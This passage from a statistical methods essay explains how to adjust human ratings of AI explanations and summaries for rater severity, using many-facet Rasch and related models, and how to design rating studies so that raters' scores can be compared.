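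Suppose the severe rater scores 49 explanations with θ = 1, and the scores vary exactly as much as the model predicts. The rater then scores an excellent explanation (θ = 3) as 0. The expected score was 2.79 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so the squared standardized residual is about 39. Outfit rises to 1.76, but infit only to 1.21. A high outfit with an ordinary infit therefore suggests a few strange scores, perhaps from clicking the wrong button, while a high infit suggests a lasting problem.

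Linacre recommends infit values between 0.5 and 1.5, and others prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. In the German exam, infit ranged from 0.75 to 1.39, so most raters were consistent even though they differed greatly in severity. Low values also deserve attention because, according to Eckes, they can indicate centrality, halo, or raters who consult each other.

*Separation reliability* is the share of the variance in a set of estimates that does not come from measurement error. A value near 1 is desirable for explanations, because it means researchers can tell them apart, but undesirable for raters, because it means they reliably differ in severity. The raters of the German exam had a value of 0.98. The ratings that Chouman and colleagues collected would probably show the worst combination, with a high value for raters and a low one for explanations.

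Thresholds show whether people use the scale as intended. In the exam they were −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70, so each level was the most likely score over some range of proficiency. Thresholds are *disordered* when they don't increase from one level to the next. If raters choose between "no", "maybe" and "yes", and the thresholds are 0.5 and −0.5, "maybe" is never the most likely answer, and its probability peaks at about 23%. The model allows this, but it suggests that "maybe" has no clear meaning for the raters. Researchers can define it better or merge it with another category.

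Finally, analysts can add a term for each combination of rater and criterion to test whether a rater's severity depends on the criterion. Eckes found large deviations in 10 of 54 such combinations (19%), compared with 4% of rater-writer combinations. Many raters were relatively strict on one criterion and relatively lenient on another. The same may be true of the experts in the study by Chouman and colleagues, since the gap between them and the beginners varied by criterion.

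All these diagnostics compare a rater's scores with those expected from the rest of the data, so they can't detect an error that all raters share. If every rater gives high scores to fluent but false explanations, the model can still fit well.

### What the model assumes

The model gives each explanation a single θ, so it assumes that all the criteria measure one dimension. A fluent but false explanation might get 3 for clarity and 0 for faithfulness, while a clumsy but true one gets 0 and 3. If the same raters scored both, the equal totals produce the same θ, which describes neither clarity nor faithfulness. Poor fit may reveal the problem, but a halo effect can hide it, because raters who let fluency influence their faithfulness scores make the two criteria look like one. Analysing such criteria separately is safer.

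The model also assumes *local independence*, which means that once we know the quality, severity, difficulty and thresholds, one score should not help predict another. Scores violate this assumption when raters confer or show a strong halo effect. The estimates may still be about right, but they will look more precise than they are because the model counts the same evidence more than once.

Each rater's severity must also be stable. If a rater is strict in the first week and lenient in the second, the model adjusts for roughly the average severity, so its estimates for the first week's explanations are too low. If those explanations all describe one AI system and the second week's all describe another, the change in the rater looks like a difference between the systems. Some extended models let severity change over time.

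Shared raters or shared explanations must also connect every part of the data. Otherwise each part has its own origin, as if separate laboratories had each fitted the model to their own data. Software may still print estimates for all the parts, but differences between estimates from unconnected parts will be arbitrary.

A less obvious assumption is that every rater can recognise quality. Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025) point out in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* that the model always gives better work a higher chance of passing, however strict or lenient the rater. Rater D in the earlier example preferred fluent explanations to correct ones, so the model cannot describe this rater at any level of severity.

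### Why many ratings of one explanation are not independent evidence

Suppose we want to know how good a method's explanations are, and 100 people rate one of them. They tell us a lot about that explanation but little about the next one the method will produce. Let the variance between the method's explanations be 0.25 and the variance of the rating noise 0.5, and ignore severity. If J explanations each have R ratings, the variance of the overall mean is

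0.25 / J + 0.5 / (J × R).

| Design | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 explanation, 100 raters | 100 | 0.50 |
| 100 explanations, 1 rater each | 100 | 0.09 |

An analysis that treated all 100 ratings as independent would report 0.09 in both cases. The many-facet Rasch model makes this assumption when θ stands for the method, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the ratings together as if each were of a new explanation. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) describes the equivalent problem in testing, where several raters score the same answer. As the number of raters grows, the estimate of a student's ability appears to become infinitely precise, even though the student answers no more questions.

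Their hierarchical rater model adds a layer. A student's ability determines the quality of each answer, which the model represents as an unobserved "ideal" rating ξ (xi). Raters then try to report that ideal rating, with errors. The probability that a rater gives a score of k is proportional to

exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / (2ψ²)),

where φ (phi) is the rater's bias, negative for a severe rater, and ψ (psi) is the rater's inconsistency. More raters can only pin down ξ, so the number of answers limits how precisely anyone can know the ability. For explanations, the method takes the student's place and each explanation is an answer.

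Patz and colleagues fitted the model to a Florida mathematics test. On three of its questions, the least consistent rater had a φ of −0.25 and a ψ of 0.72. On a five-category question, these values imply that the rater would score a 2-point answer as 2 only about 52% of the time and as 1 about 32% of the time. Two other raters had ψ values of 0.05 and 0.06, so they almost always gave the ideal rating.

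They also compared the two models on simulated scores for 500 students, with three raters for each of five answers. For a student in the middle of the distribution, the 95% interval was 1.26 logits wide under the many-facet model and 2.18 under the hierarchical model. They list intervals for five students from across the range. The hierarchical model's intervals contained the true ability for all five, and the many-facet model's for three. The comparison favours the hierarchical model, because they used it to generate the scores, but it shows that the many-facet model's intervals can be far too narrow when ratings of the same answer depend on one another.

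The model infers the "ideal" rating, ξ, from the observed ratings, and Patz and colleagues call it essentially a consensus rating. If all the raters believe the same fluent falsehood, ξ will be too high. The model also leaves out halo effects, though Robitzsch and Steinfeld describe models that add a term for them.

Linacre responds in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* that the right model depends on the role raters are meant to play. If they are independent experts with their own legitimate views, each rater adds new information, as another test question would. If they are scoring machines who should all produce the one true rating, additional raters only help establish that rating. He adds that, in practice, instructions to raters usually combine the two roles.

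Linacre's distinction is useful for explanations. When raters judge whether an explanation is clear to users, each rater is another user, and a disagreement may mean that the explanation is clear to some and not to others. When they judge whether it is faithful, raters who disagree cannot all be right, because faithfulness depends on a fact about the model. But even if a hundred users find one explanation clear, that is poor evidence about the method's other explanations.

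Linacre also objects that the hierarchical model measures severity in raw score points, so near the end of the scale its formula can favour a score that doesn't exist. The model excludes such scores, which he argues makes lenient raters look even more lenient and severe raters even more severe.

### Should the model adapt to the raters?

The basic model allows raters to differ only in severity. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, add two more differences. With criteria in place of their tasks, their model is

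log(P_k / P_(k-1)) = α_r α_c (θ − δ − ρ − τ_rk).

The first addition is α_r, the rater's consistency. A rater with a low α_r responds weakly to differences in quality, so their scores look more random. The second is a separate set of thresholds τ_rk for each rater, which captures *range restriction*, the overuse of a few categories (centrality is one form). The remaining term, α_c, lets criteria differ in how well they separate good work from bad.

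Uto and Ueno tested their model on essays by 34 university students, who also rated one another's work. They repeatedly drew five random ratings per student, estimated each student's ability from them, and checked how well the estimates from different draws agreed. The average correlation was 0.65 with their model, 0.62 with a Rasch model that had separate thresholds for each rater, and 0.60 with plain averages. The gains are modest and might not appear in a small study, because the researchers had first estimated the raters' characteristics from the full set of ratings. Agreement between sets of raters also doesn't show that their ratings were accurate.

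They also recruited ten more raters and told them how to behave. The model correctly identified the two strict raters and the lenient one. Three others had to read each essay within 15 seconds, but their estimated consistency was not low. Hasty raters can apparently be consistent, perhaps because they all react to the same superficial features. A high α_r therefore does not show that a rater has read an explanation carefully.

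Advocates of the Rasch model object to this approach. Linacre argues in the Winsteps note that analysts should start from the property they want to measure, whereas statisticians usually look for a model that fits the data. In his view, scores that don't fit the model give a distorted picture of that property. They may still reveal something important about the measuring instrument or how people used it, such as a wrong answer key or bored students. An analyst who adds a parameter for every irregularity gets a better fit but may never discover that the scoring guide was ambiguous.

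Robitzsch and Steinfeld reject the claim that Rasch models are statistically superior, and expect a model with extra parameters to fit better in nearly every case. They defend the Rasch model because it gives every rater and every criterion equal weight. A model with consistency parameters estimates these weights from the data, which can threaten validity if the researchers meant all the criteria or raters to contribute equally.

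This argument seems strong for explanations. Suppose eight laypeople and two specialists rate a set of explanations, and only the specialists notice that the most fluent ones are false. The specialists' scores will not follow the same pattern as the other eight raters' scores, so a flexible model will probably assign the specialists a low α_r and give their scores little weight. It is better to use such a model to find unusual raters, ask why they disagree, and take the scores from a model that weights all raters equally. If researchers know that some raters answered at random, they can exclude them for that reason.

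Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations* describes intermediate options, proposed by Elliott and Buttery (2022), that stay within the Rasch family but allow a rater's severity to vary between items, the thresholds to vary between raters, or both. None has a consistency parameter, so none gives more weight to raters who follow the majority.

The amount of data also limits the choice. Linacre suggests at least 30 observations for each rater or other element and 10 for each category. In simulations by Uto and Ueno with 30 people, three tasks and five raters, the typical error was 0.09 for severity but 0.39 for consistency. With 100 people and five tasks, the error for consistency fell to 0.13. Large testing programmes have enough data. ACER's *The Analysis of Rater Effects*, for example, uses 16 raters and the writing of 8,296 pupils. Studies of explanations with three to five raters can often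 estimate severity, but they provide little evidence about the wider pool those raters came from.

### Z-scores and mixed-effects regression

A common shortcut is to convert each rater's scores to *z-scores* by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This removes constant differences in severity and spreads out the scores of raters who stay near the middle of the scale. It works reasonably well when all raters have scored the same explanations, or large random samples of them, and only the order of the explanations matters.

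It fails when raters have scored explanations of different quality. In this example, the two raters are equally strict, but one scored explanations from a good method and the other scored explanations from a poor one.

| | Scores | Mean | Z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, good method | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Rater 2, poor method | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

The real difference of two points has disappeared. The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a developer converts last year's and this year's ratings separately, the average will be exactly zero in both years, even if people have stopped understanding the explanations.

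Z-scores can also fail to remove differences in severity. In the German exam, raters 10 and 14 gave average scores of 3.48 and 3.45, so subtracting the means would treat them as about equally strict. The model, which uses the overlap between raters, estimated that rater 14 was more severe by 2.85 logits, with fair averages of 3.94 for rater 10 and 3.15 for rater 14. Rater 14 had scored better essays, and subtracting the means would have penalised the people who wrote them.

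Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. If a rater correctly judges four explanations to be almost equally good and gives them 3, 3, 3 and 4, the last one gets a z-score of 1.73. That one-point difference, which may be noise, then counts for more than the difference between a 4 and a 5 from rater 1.

*Mixed-effects regression* avoids most of these problems. It models each score as the sum of quality, severity, difficulty and noise, and fits all the scores at once. The analyst treats quality and severity as random draws from two distributions, and the regression pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose the variance of severity is 0.15 and the noise variance is 0.6. If a rater scores eight explanations of known quality and appears 0.6 points too strict, the regression corrects for 8 / (8 + 0.6 / 0.15) = 0.67 of that amount, or 0.4 points. This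 reduces the risk of mistaking scores that are low by chance for severity. The method can mislead if a study gives its strictest raters the worst explanations, because it assumes severity and quality are unrelated.

Ordinary mixed-effects regression also treats a severity gap as a fixed number of points, which is wrong near the top of the scale, as the example of two raters with severities of −0.5 and +0.5 showed. Robitzsch and Steinfeld nevertheless defend this kind of model. With enough data, it recovers the averages and correlations of the scores correctly, and it avoids a bias that fair averages can have near the ends of the scale when each person has few ratings. People without statistical training also find points easier to interpret than logits. The model may be good enough for comparing the averages of two methods, but it is riskier for adjusting individual scores close to the maximum.

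*Hierarchical Generalized Linear Models for the Analysis of Judge Ratings* shows that the many-facet Rasch model is a special case of mixed-effects regression, with a random effect for the person tested and fixed effects for questions and judges. Researchers can therefore start with the regression they know and replace its numerical outcome with ordered categories when scores bunch near the top, though both methods need overlapping ratings.

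## What changes when AI evaluations are adjusted for severity

Researchers have only recently begun to fit the many-facet Rasch model to ratings of AI output. For example, *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies it to human safety moderators. The studies in this section deal with news summaries, hate speech and a tutoring program's replies to students, so none is direct evidence about explanations of AI systems.

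### A new ranking of summarization systems

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyses ratings that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study that trained language models to write summaries people prefer. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems, counting the human-written reference summaries and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article.

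The dataset contains 6,312 ratings. Agreement between raters was moderate at best, with a weighted kappa of 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed scores, since most raters seldom used the lower end of the scale and often gave a 7. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time but differed by more than one point 22.6% of the time.

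T5, a large language model fine-tuned on news summaries, had the highest raw mean score of the trained systems. A 6.7-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the same kind of summaries came second, and a model of the same size trained on human feedback came third. When the scores were adjusted with the many-facet Rasch model, the larger human-feedback model moved to first place and a smaller one to second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent the systems' relative standing, and that some systems look strong only because lenient raters scored them. They call the work "a proof-of-concept rather than a definitive measurement analysis".

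### Whether the adjusted means share an origin

The new ranking compares numbers from 19 different models, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate one for each system. No such model can determine its own zero point from the data, so each needs a convention. It can't have been to set average quality to zero, since all 19 systems would then have tied. If each model instead set the average severity of its raters to zero, as is usual, then

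adjusted mean of a system = mean quality − mean severity of that system's raters.

When each system's ratings are adjusted in a separate model, the adjustment removes differences in severity among that system's raters but leaves their average severity in the result. Suppose system X has a true mean quality of 1.0 logits and its raters have an average severity of 0.5, while system Y has a true mean quality of 0.6 and its raters have an average severity of 0. Separate models would give estimates of 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y, which is the wrong order. The same problem arises with the criteria if each model also sets their average difficulty to zero.

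Whether this matters depends on who scored what.

| Who scored the systems | Raw means | Separately fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters, in equal shares | Severity cancels out | Severity cancels out |
| The same raters, in unequal shares | Severity distorts the comparison | Can correct it, if each rater is equally strict on every system |
| Different raters | Severity distorts the comparison | Severity still distorts it |

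The OpenAI data seem closest to the first row, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. In that case, lenient raters can't have favoured T5 by much. If summaries were instead assigned very unevenly, the second row would apply and the scores could be corrected, but only if each rater held every system to the same standard. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that individual raters' severity estimates varied from system to system.

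The size of the gap also makes severity an unlikely explanation. Stiennon and colleagues report mean overall quality of 5.92 for T5, 5.25 for the larger human-feedback model and 4.86 for the smaller one. If strict raters score one point below lenient ones, closing the gap of 0.67 would require strict raters to supply 67 percentage points more of the larger model's ratings than of T5's. The gap of 1.06 for the smaller model would be impossible to close this way. (The reanalysis averaged all four criteria, on which T5's lead may be smaller.)

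Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish support their reading by noting that the raters of the larger human-feedback model were scoring severely. But a severity estimate from a statistical model fitted only to that system's ratings measures its raters relative to one another, so it can't show that they were strict as a group. If the estimated severities average more than zero, the statistical model has added that average to its estimate of the system's quality.

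Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with the system as a further facet, but could not estimate it because of identification problems. One likely reason is that every summary belongs to just one system, so raising a system's term by one logit and lowering the quality of all its summaries by one logit leaves every prediction unchanged. A simpler joint model would avoid this by leaving out the system term, estimating the quality of all the summaries together with one severity per rater, and then averaging the results by system. The overlap between raters that they describe should be enough to connect the data, and all 19 means would then have the same zero point.

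In *Rating the Raters*, a study of hate speech ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) handle the problem more carefully. They fitted one model to people's ratings of social media comments and another to ratings by nine language models. A question's difficulty on one scale cannot be compared directly with its difficulty on the other, although the distance between two questions can. So they shifted the human scale until the question about the comment's sentiment had the same difficulty on both. This makes every comparison depend on that one question working in the same way for people and AI models. In a second analysis, they fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human data and estimated only the AI raters' severities and thresholds. For the OpenAI data, the equivalent would be to estimate each rater's severity once from all the systems and then hold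 it fixed.

### Other reasons for the new order

One shift in the ranking, the larger human-feedback model's move from third place to second, cannot be due to severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a statistical model with no rater parameters, again separately for each system, and its results showed the same move.

Converting scores to logits can change how systems rank even when all raters are equally strict. Suppose raters accept one of system P's two summaries 95% of the time and the other 45% of the time, and accept both of system Q's summaries 75% of the time. Q has the higher average, 75% against 70%. In logits, P's summaries are at 2.94 and −0.20, with a mean of 1.37, and Q's are both at 1.10, so P ranks first. Logits give extra weight to excellent summaries, and many summaries in this dataset scored near the top of the scale. A summary that every rater scored 7 on every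 criterion has no finite estimate, so its value depends on how the software treats such cases.

The model also had many parameters for the amount of data. If each of the 6,312 ratings is a score on one criterion, each rater gave about 22 scores per system on average. That is below the 30 that Linacre suggests for estimating one rater's severity, and this version of the model also estimated a separate set of thresholds for each rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that some threshold estimates may be noisy because of small samples.

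Length is a better documented reason for T5's lead. Its summaries averaged 316 characters, compared with 175 for the larger human-feedback model. Stiennon and colleagues found that longer summaries tended to score higher, and that the human-feedback model nearly matched T5 at similar lengths. The first three sentences of the article, at 475 characters, scored highest, with 6.23. Adjusting for length would therefore help the human-feedback models too. Unlike adjusting for rater severity, however, it could remove real differences in quality, because shorter summaries may leave out important information.

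The findings about individual raters are better supported than the ranking because they compare people who scored the same system, and so need no common origin across systems. Three raters were mostly severe across the separate models and three others were consistently lenient. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale for many systems, which would give a project manager good reason to talk to that rater.

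### Replies from a programming tutor

The application closest to explanations is a 2026 study of a chatbot that helps students find mistakes in their code. The chatbot explains the student's program, not the AI system, but raters judge its replies on similar properties. *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, by Shin, Li and colleagues, uses 249 exchanges from a university C++ course, one per student. Two experts scored every reply on whether it identified the mistake, located it, gave relevant guidance, gave accurate guidance and suggested correct next steps. The researchers counted "partial" as "no", which gave them 2,490 yes-or-no scores.

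Their model is *explanatory*, which means that it includes features of the situation that might account for the scores. In its main version,

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ − ρ + γv,

where v is 1 if the student supplied enough information and 0 otherwise, and γ (gamma) is the effect of this on a given criterion. The model is also *Bayesian*. It starts with a prior distribution for each unknown, here centred on zero, and updates it with the data. The results are therefore ranges of plausible values as well as single estimates.

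Adjusting for rater severity changed almost nothing. The two experts' severities were −0.036 and +0.036 logits, a difference that could change the chance of a "yes" by no more than about two percentage points. They had trained together, scored 20 practice exchanges and met to resolve ambiguities, which may have aligned their standards. A single severity estimate for each expert doesn't show how they differed on individual criteria. The first expert said "yes" six percentage points more often than the second on locating the mistake, but four points less often on correct next steps.

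The order of the criteria did change. Relevant guidance was the hardest criterion to meet in the raw scores, but the two diagnostic criteria were much harder in the model's results. Shin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's main weakness is diagnosing mistakes. Rater severity can't have caused this change, because the two raters were almost equally strict and both scored everything.

The cause seems to be the type of query the published estimates describe. Shin and colleagues say the estimates come from the version of the model that leaves out the topic of the student's query. With the published values, that version's formula predicts that only about 25% of replies would meet the first criterion, but 52% did. The last column of the table adds the topic effects published for a larger version of the model, weighted by how often each topic occurred, and assumes that reply quality has a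 standard deviation of 1.

| Criterion | Experts' "yes" rate | Published baseline | Prediction with topic effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 52% | 19% | 52% |
| Locates the mistake | 51% | 18% | 51% |
| Gives relevant guidance | 40% | 50% | 39% |
| Guidance is accurate | 89% | 82% | 89% |
| Next steps are correct | 85% | 81% | 85% |

The match is so close that the published difficulties probably come from the larger model. If so, the baseline is a student who gave too little information and whose query touched none of the five topics. Such queries were rare or absent, because one topic applied to 239 of the 249 exchanges. For the queries students actually sent, guidance was the hardest criterion, as it was in the raw scores.

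Sufficient information raised the estimated chance of a "yes" by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the criterion, but the effect was uncertain because every 94% interval included zero. Only about 5% of the queries lacked sufficient information, partly because the researchers excluded others that the chatbot had refused to answer. People who study explanations could learn from this design, since the difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour also depends on the case. They would need to deliberately include enough hard cases and report adjusted results for a case that actually occurs.

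### Difficulty that remains after adjustment

Some scores remain hard to predict even after adjusting for severity. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) examined what the adjustment left unexplained in ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 fairly small AI models had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to the human and AI ratings.

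The study defined *residual hardness* for each summary and criterion as the average absolute difference between the raters' actual scores and the model's expected scores. For example, if the expected scores for two raters are 4.2 and 3.6, but they actually give 5 and 2, the residual hardness is (0.8 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.2.

People and AI models agreed to some extent on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37 between their quality estimates) but hardly at all on which judgments were hard (0.15). Between just the three human experts and the seven largest AI models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for residual hardness. Consistency was harder for the AI models, with 75% of their consistency judgments above their overall median for hardness, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, with 57% of their coherence judgments above their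 median, compared with 35% for the AI models.

Fitting separate models is less of a problem here than in the reanalysis of the OpenAI data, because adding a constant to one set of estimates does not change a correlation. Residuals could still differ in size for reasons specific to each model, so Cong and colleagues also fitted a single model to all the ratings. This raised the correlation for residual hardness only slightly, to 0.17.

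It is less clear what residual hardness measures. The model gives each summary one quality value for all four criteria. If every rater gives a summary 5 for fluency and 2 for consistency, the model predicts something in between for both, and the summary looks hard to judge even though the raters agree perfectly. This may be more common in the AI ratings. Hardness was closely tied to disagreement between human raters, with rank correlations of −0.83 to −0.87 with a weighted measure of agreement, compared with only −0.37 to −0.62 for the AI raters. Cong and colleagues accept that hardness can reflect a poorly fitting model as well as disagreement. Noise in the averages could also help explain the low correlation between people and AI models.

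A high residual is best treated as a reason to examine the explanation. Raters may disagree because the explanation is ambiguous, or they may agree that it is clear but false, which a single quality value cannot represent. Adjusting for severity would not resolve either problem.

### When adjustment can change a ranking

Suppose each rater is equally strict with every system. On a scale where severity simply subtracts points, the difference between the raw means of systems A and B is then

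quality of A − quality of B − Σ (share of A's scores − share of B's scores) × severity,

where the sum runs over the raters. If every rater supplies the same share of each system's scores, the last term is zero however strict the raters are. Adjusting for severity then has nothing to correct. This was the situation in the tutoring study, where both experts scored every reply.

Adjusting for severity can change a comparison between two systems a great deal when raters score unequal shares of each. If a rater who is one point too strict supplies half of A's scores and none of B's, A's average falls by half a point. Small panels are likely to differ in average severity even when researchers assign raters at random. If each system has its own R raters, and severity has a variance of 0.15 as in the earlier regression example, the typical gap between the two panels' average severities is √(2 ×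 0.15 / R). This is 0.32 points with three raters per system and 0.10 with thirty. A model can correct the gap only if shared raters or shared material connect the two panels.

If adjusting for severity changes a ranking even though every rater scored every system equally often, differences in overall severity are not the reason. Researchers should then check whether the estimates share an origin, whether the change comes from converting scores to logits, and whether the model gives some raters more weight than others. Some raters may also be strict with only one kind of system. Having every rater score every system equally often does not cancel this out, and a model with a single severity per rater can't correct it.

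## Which raters should score which explanations

A *rating design* is the plan of which raters score which explanations, and researchers choose it before collecting scores. The design determines whether a rater model can separate a rater's severity from an explanation's quality, and a good design can make that separation unnecessary.

### Crossed, nested and incomplete designs

In a *crossed* design, every rater scores every explanation.

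| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

In a *nested* design, each group of raters has explanations of its own.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Rater B | ✓ | ✓ | | |
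| Rater C | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater D | | | ✓ | ✓ |

A design is *incomplete* if not every rater scores every explanation. Nesting is an extreme case. In a milder case, each rater scores some of the same explanations as two other raters.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Rater B | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Rater C | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater D | ✓ | | | ✓ |

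The nested and overlapping designs both use eight ratings, with two raters per explanation. But only the overlapping design lets us compare raters A and C, who have no explanation in common. A and B both scored explanation 2, and B and C both scored explanation 3, so we can compare A and C through their differences from B.

Nested designs often arise by accident. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that pairs of raters who never change partners can split the data into disconnected subsets, and advises organisers to analyse the first ratings immediately, while they can still reassign raters. Comparing the averages of two published studies also creates a nested design if the studies share no raters or explanations.

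### Connectedness

We can draw any design as a graph, with a point for each rater and each explanation, and a line for each rating. The design is *connected* if we can follow the lines from any point to any other. The overlapping design is connected because it forms a single ring, while the nested design splits into two separate parts.

The many-facet Rasch model shows what goes wrong between islands. Suppose pool 1 and pool 2 share no raters and no explanations. Add a constant c to the severity of everyone in pool 2, and add the same constant to the quality of everything pool 2 scored. For any of pool 2's ratings, the log-odds of each step are then

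(θ + c) − δ − (ρ + c) − τ_k = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k.

The predicted scores are the same for every value of c. Pool 2 may consist of average raters judging mediocre explanations, or of raters who are one logit stricter judging explanations that are one logit better. Collecting more ratings of the same kind won't help an analyst tell which is true. Setting the average severity to zero doesn't help either. If the pools are equally large, the analyst can raise pool 2's severities by half a logit, lower pool 1's by half a logit and shift the qualities to match, without changing the average severity or any predicted score.

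Using the same criteria in both pools does not connect them, because δ plays no part in the cancellation. Even shared raters can leave the pools unconnected. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Facets program, describes two judges who score four people on task X and four other people on task Y. If the first four get lower scores, they may be less able or task X may be harder. Having some people do both tasks would distinguish these possibilities.

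A line in the graph must also provide information for comparing raters. Under the Rasch model, an explanation that both pools give the top score does not help to compare them, for the same reason that explanations both raters accept drop out of the two-rater comparison. This could easily happen, because scores for explanations tend to bunch near the top.

Facets reports disconnected parts of the data as separate subsets, and estimates within a subset remain comparable. According to Winsteps, disconnection affects neither the standard errors nor the fit statistics, so an analyst who checks only those will miss it. After data collection, the only remedy is an assumption. For example, if organisers assigned people to judges at random, it is reasonable to assume that the groups are equally able on average. That assumption wouldn't be reasonable for explanations from two laboratories, because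 the explanations weren't assigned to the laboratories at random.

### Repairing a missing connection

Suppose pool 1 gives the explanations in set X an average of 4.0, and pool 2 gives those in set Y an average of 3.4. Both pools then score some of the same explanations, and pool 2's scores are 0.5 lower on average. Adding 0.5 to set Y's average gives 3.9, so most of the 0.6 gap came from pool 2's raters being more severe.

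The precision of the 3.9 depends on n, the number of explanations both pools scored. If the differences between pool 1's and pool 2's scores on these explanations have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of the correction is 1.0 / √n, which is 0.32 with 10 shared explanations and 0.10 with 100. Counting only this source of error, the 95% range for set Y is roughly 3.3 to 4.5 with 10 and 3.7 to 4.1 with 100. With 10 shared explanations, Y could therefore be much worse or much better than X, and even 100 are too few to establish a difference of 0.1.

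A correction based on a weak link can add more error than it removes. If pool 2 is only 0.2 points stricter, leaving its scores uncorrected produces an error of 0.2, while a correction based on 10 shared explanations is typically off by about 0.3.

The calculation also assumes that pool 2 is as strict on set Y as on the shared explanations. Drawing the shared explanations from both sets is therefore safer than drawing them from only one.

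### Balance instead of adjustment

A study that compares methods can avoid the problem by having every rater score every method equally often, so that severity cancels out of the comparison. Raters don't have to score the same explanations, because each can score a separate random sample from each method. Random order also matters, because if everyone scored method A first, tiredness or growing familiarity with the task would mainly affect the scores for method B.

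Balancing raters across methods seems better than relying on a model to adjust the scores afterwards. A model has to estimate each rater's severity from the overlap between raters, and the error in those estimates passes into the comparison. Balancing avoids that error. A model is still useful for finding unusual raters, such as one who gives everything a 5. Balancing requires all the methods to be in the same study, so it can't help compare two finished studies.

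### Two studies of sparse autoencoder features

Two 2024 Google DeepMind studies used balanced designs to compare types of sparse autoencoder. Raters judged whether a feature had a clear explanation and wrote one if they could, so the scores measure how explainable the features were and only indirectly reflect the quality of the explanations.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a new "Gated" sparse autoencoder with the standard type. For the language model Pythia-2.8B, five raters each judged one Gated and one standard feature from each of 15 places in the model, for a total of 150 features. For Gemma-7B, six raters did the same for 12 places and a seventh judged twice as many features, for a total of 192. Raters saw the features in random order, without knowing which autoencoder each came from, and answered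 "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the feature was interpretable.

The analysis compared each Gated feature with a standard one that the same rater had judged from the same place. With "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 and a one-sided p-value of 0.060. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are at least comparable to standard ones but may not be better. That seems right. Severity can't have caused the difference, but the sample was too small. The interval implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 1.0. If the true advantage is 0.13, a study would need about 390 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result, and this one had 171.

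The totals imply that no two raters judged the same feature. This is efficient for comparing autoencoders, because rating a new feature adds more information than a second rating of the same one. But without shared features, nobody can calculate how often two raters would agree, or tell whether a single "no" came from an obscure feature or a strict rater.

The follow-up, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), introduced another type, called JumpReLU. Its rating study used 81 of the paper's autoencoders trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, 27 each of the Gated, TopK and JumpReLU types. Five raters each judged one feature from each of the 81, in random order, giving 405 ratings in total and 135 per type. The three types received similar ratings, but a sample this size could have missed a fairly large difference. If raters say "yes" to about half the features, the 95% margin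 of error for the difference between two types is about 12 percentage points. Comparing scores by the same rater could narrow that margin.

Both studies include Gated autoencoders, but these can't be used to put all the scores on one scale because the studies share no features. The autoencoders were trained on different models, and the questions differed. Raters in the Gated study decided whether a feature was interpretable, particularly from the examples that activated it most. Raters in the JumpReLU study saw examples from the whole range of activation and decided whether a feature was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it mostly stood for one concept. If "yes" was more common in one study, the features, the question or the raters could be responsible.

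Differences within each study can be compared across studies more reliably than the scores themselves. Adding JumpReLU's advantage over Gated to Gated's advantage over the standard type gives an indirect comparison of JumpReLU with the standard type, and rater severity cancels out in each difference. This only works if the advantages would be the same for both models and both questions, which neither study tested. A direct comparison would require raters to judge features from both studies using the same question.

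### How much overlap is enough

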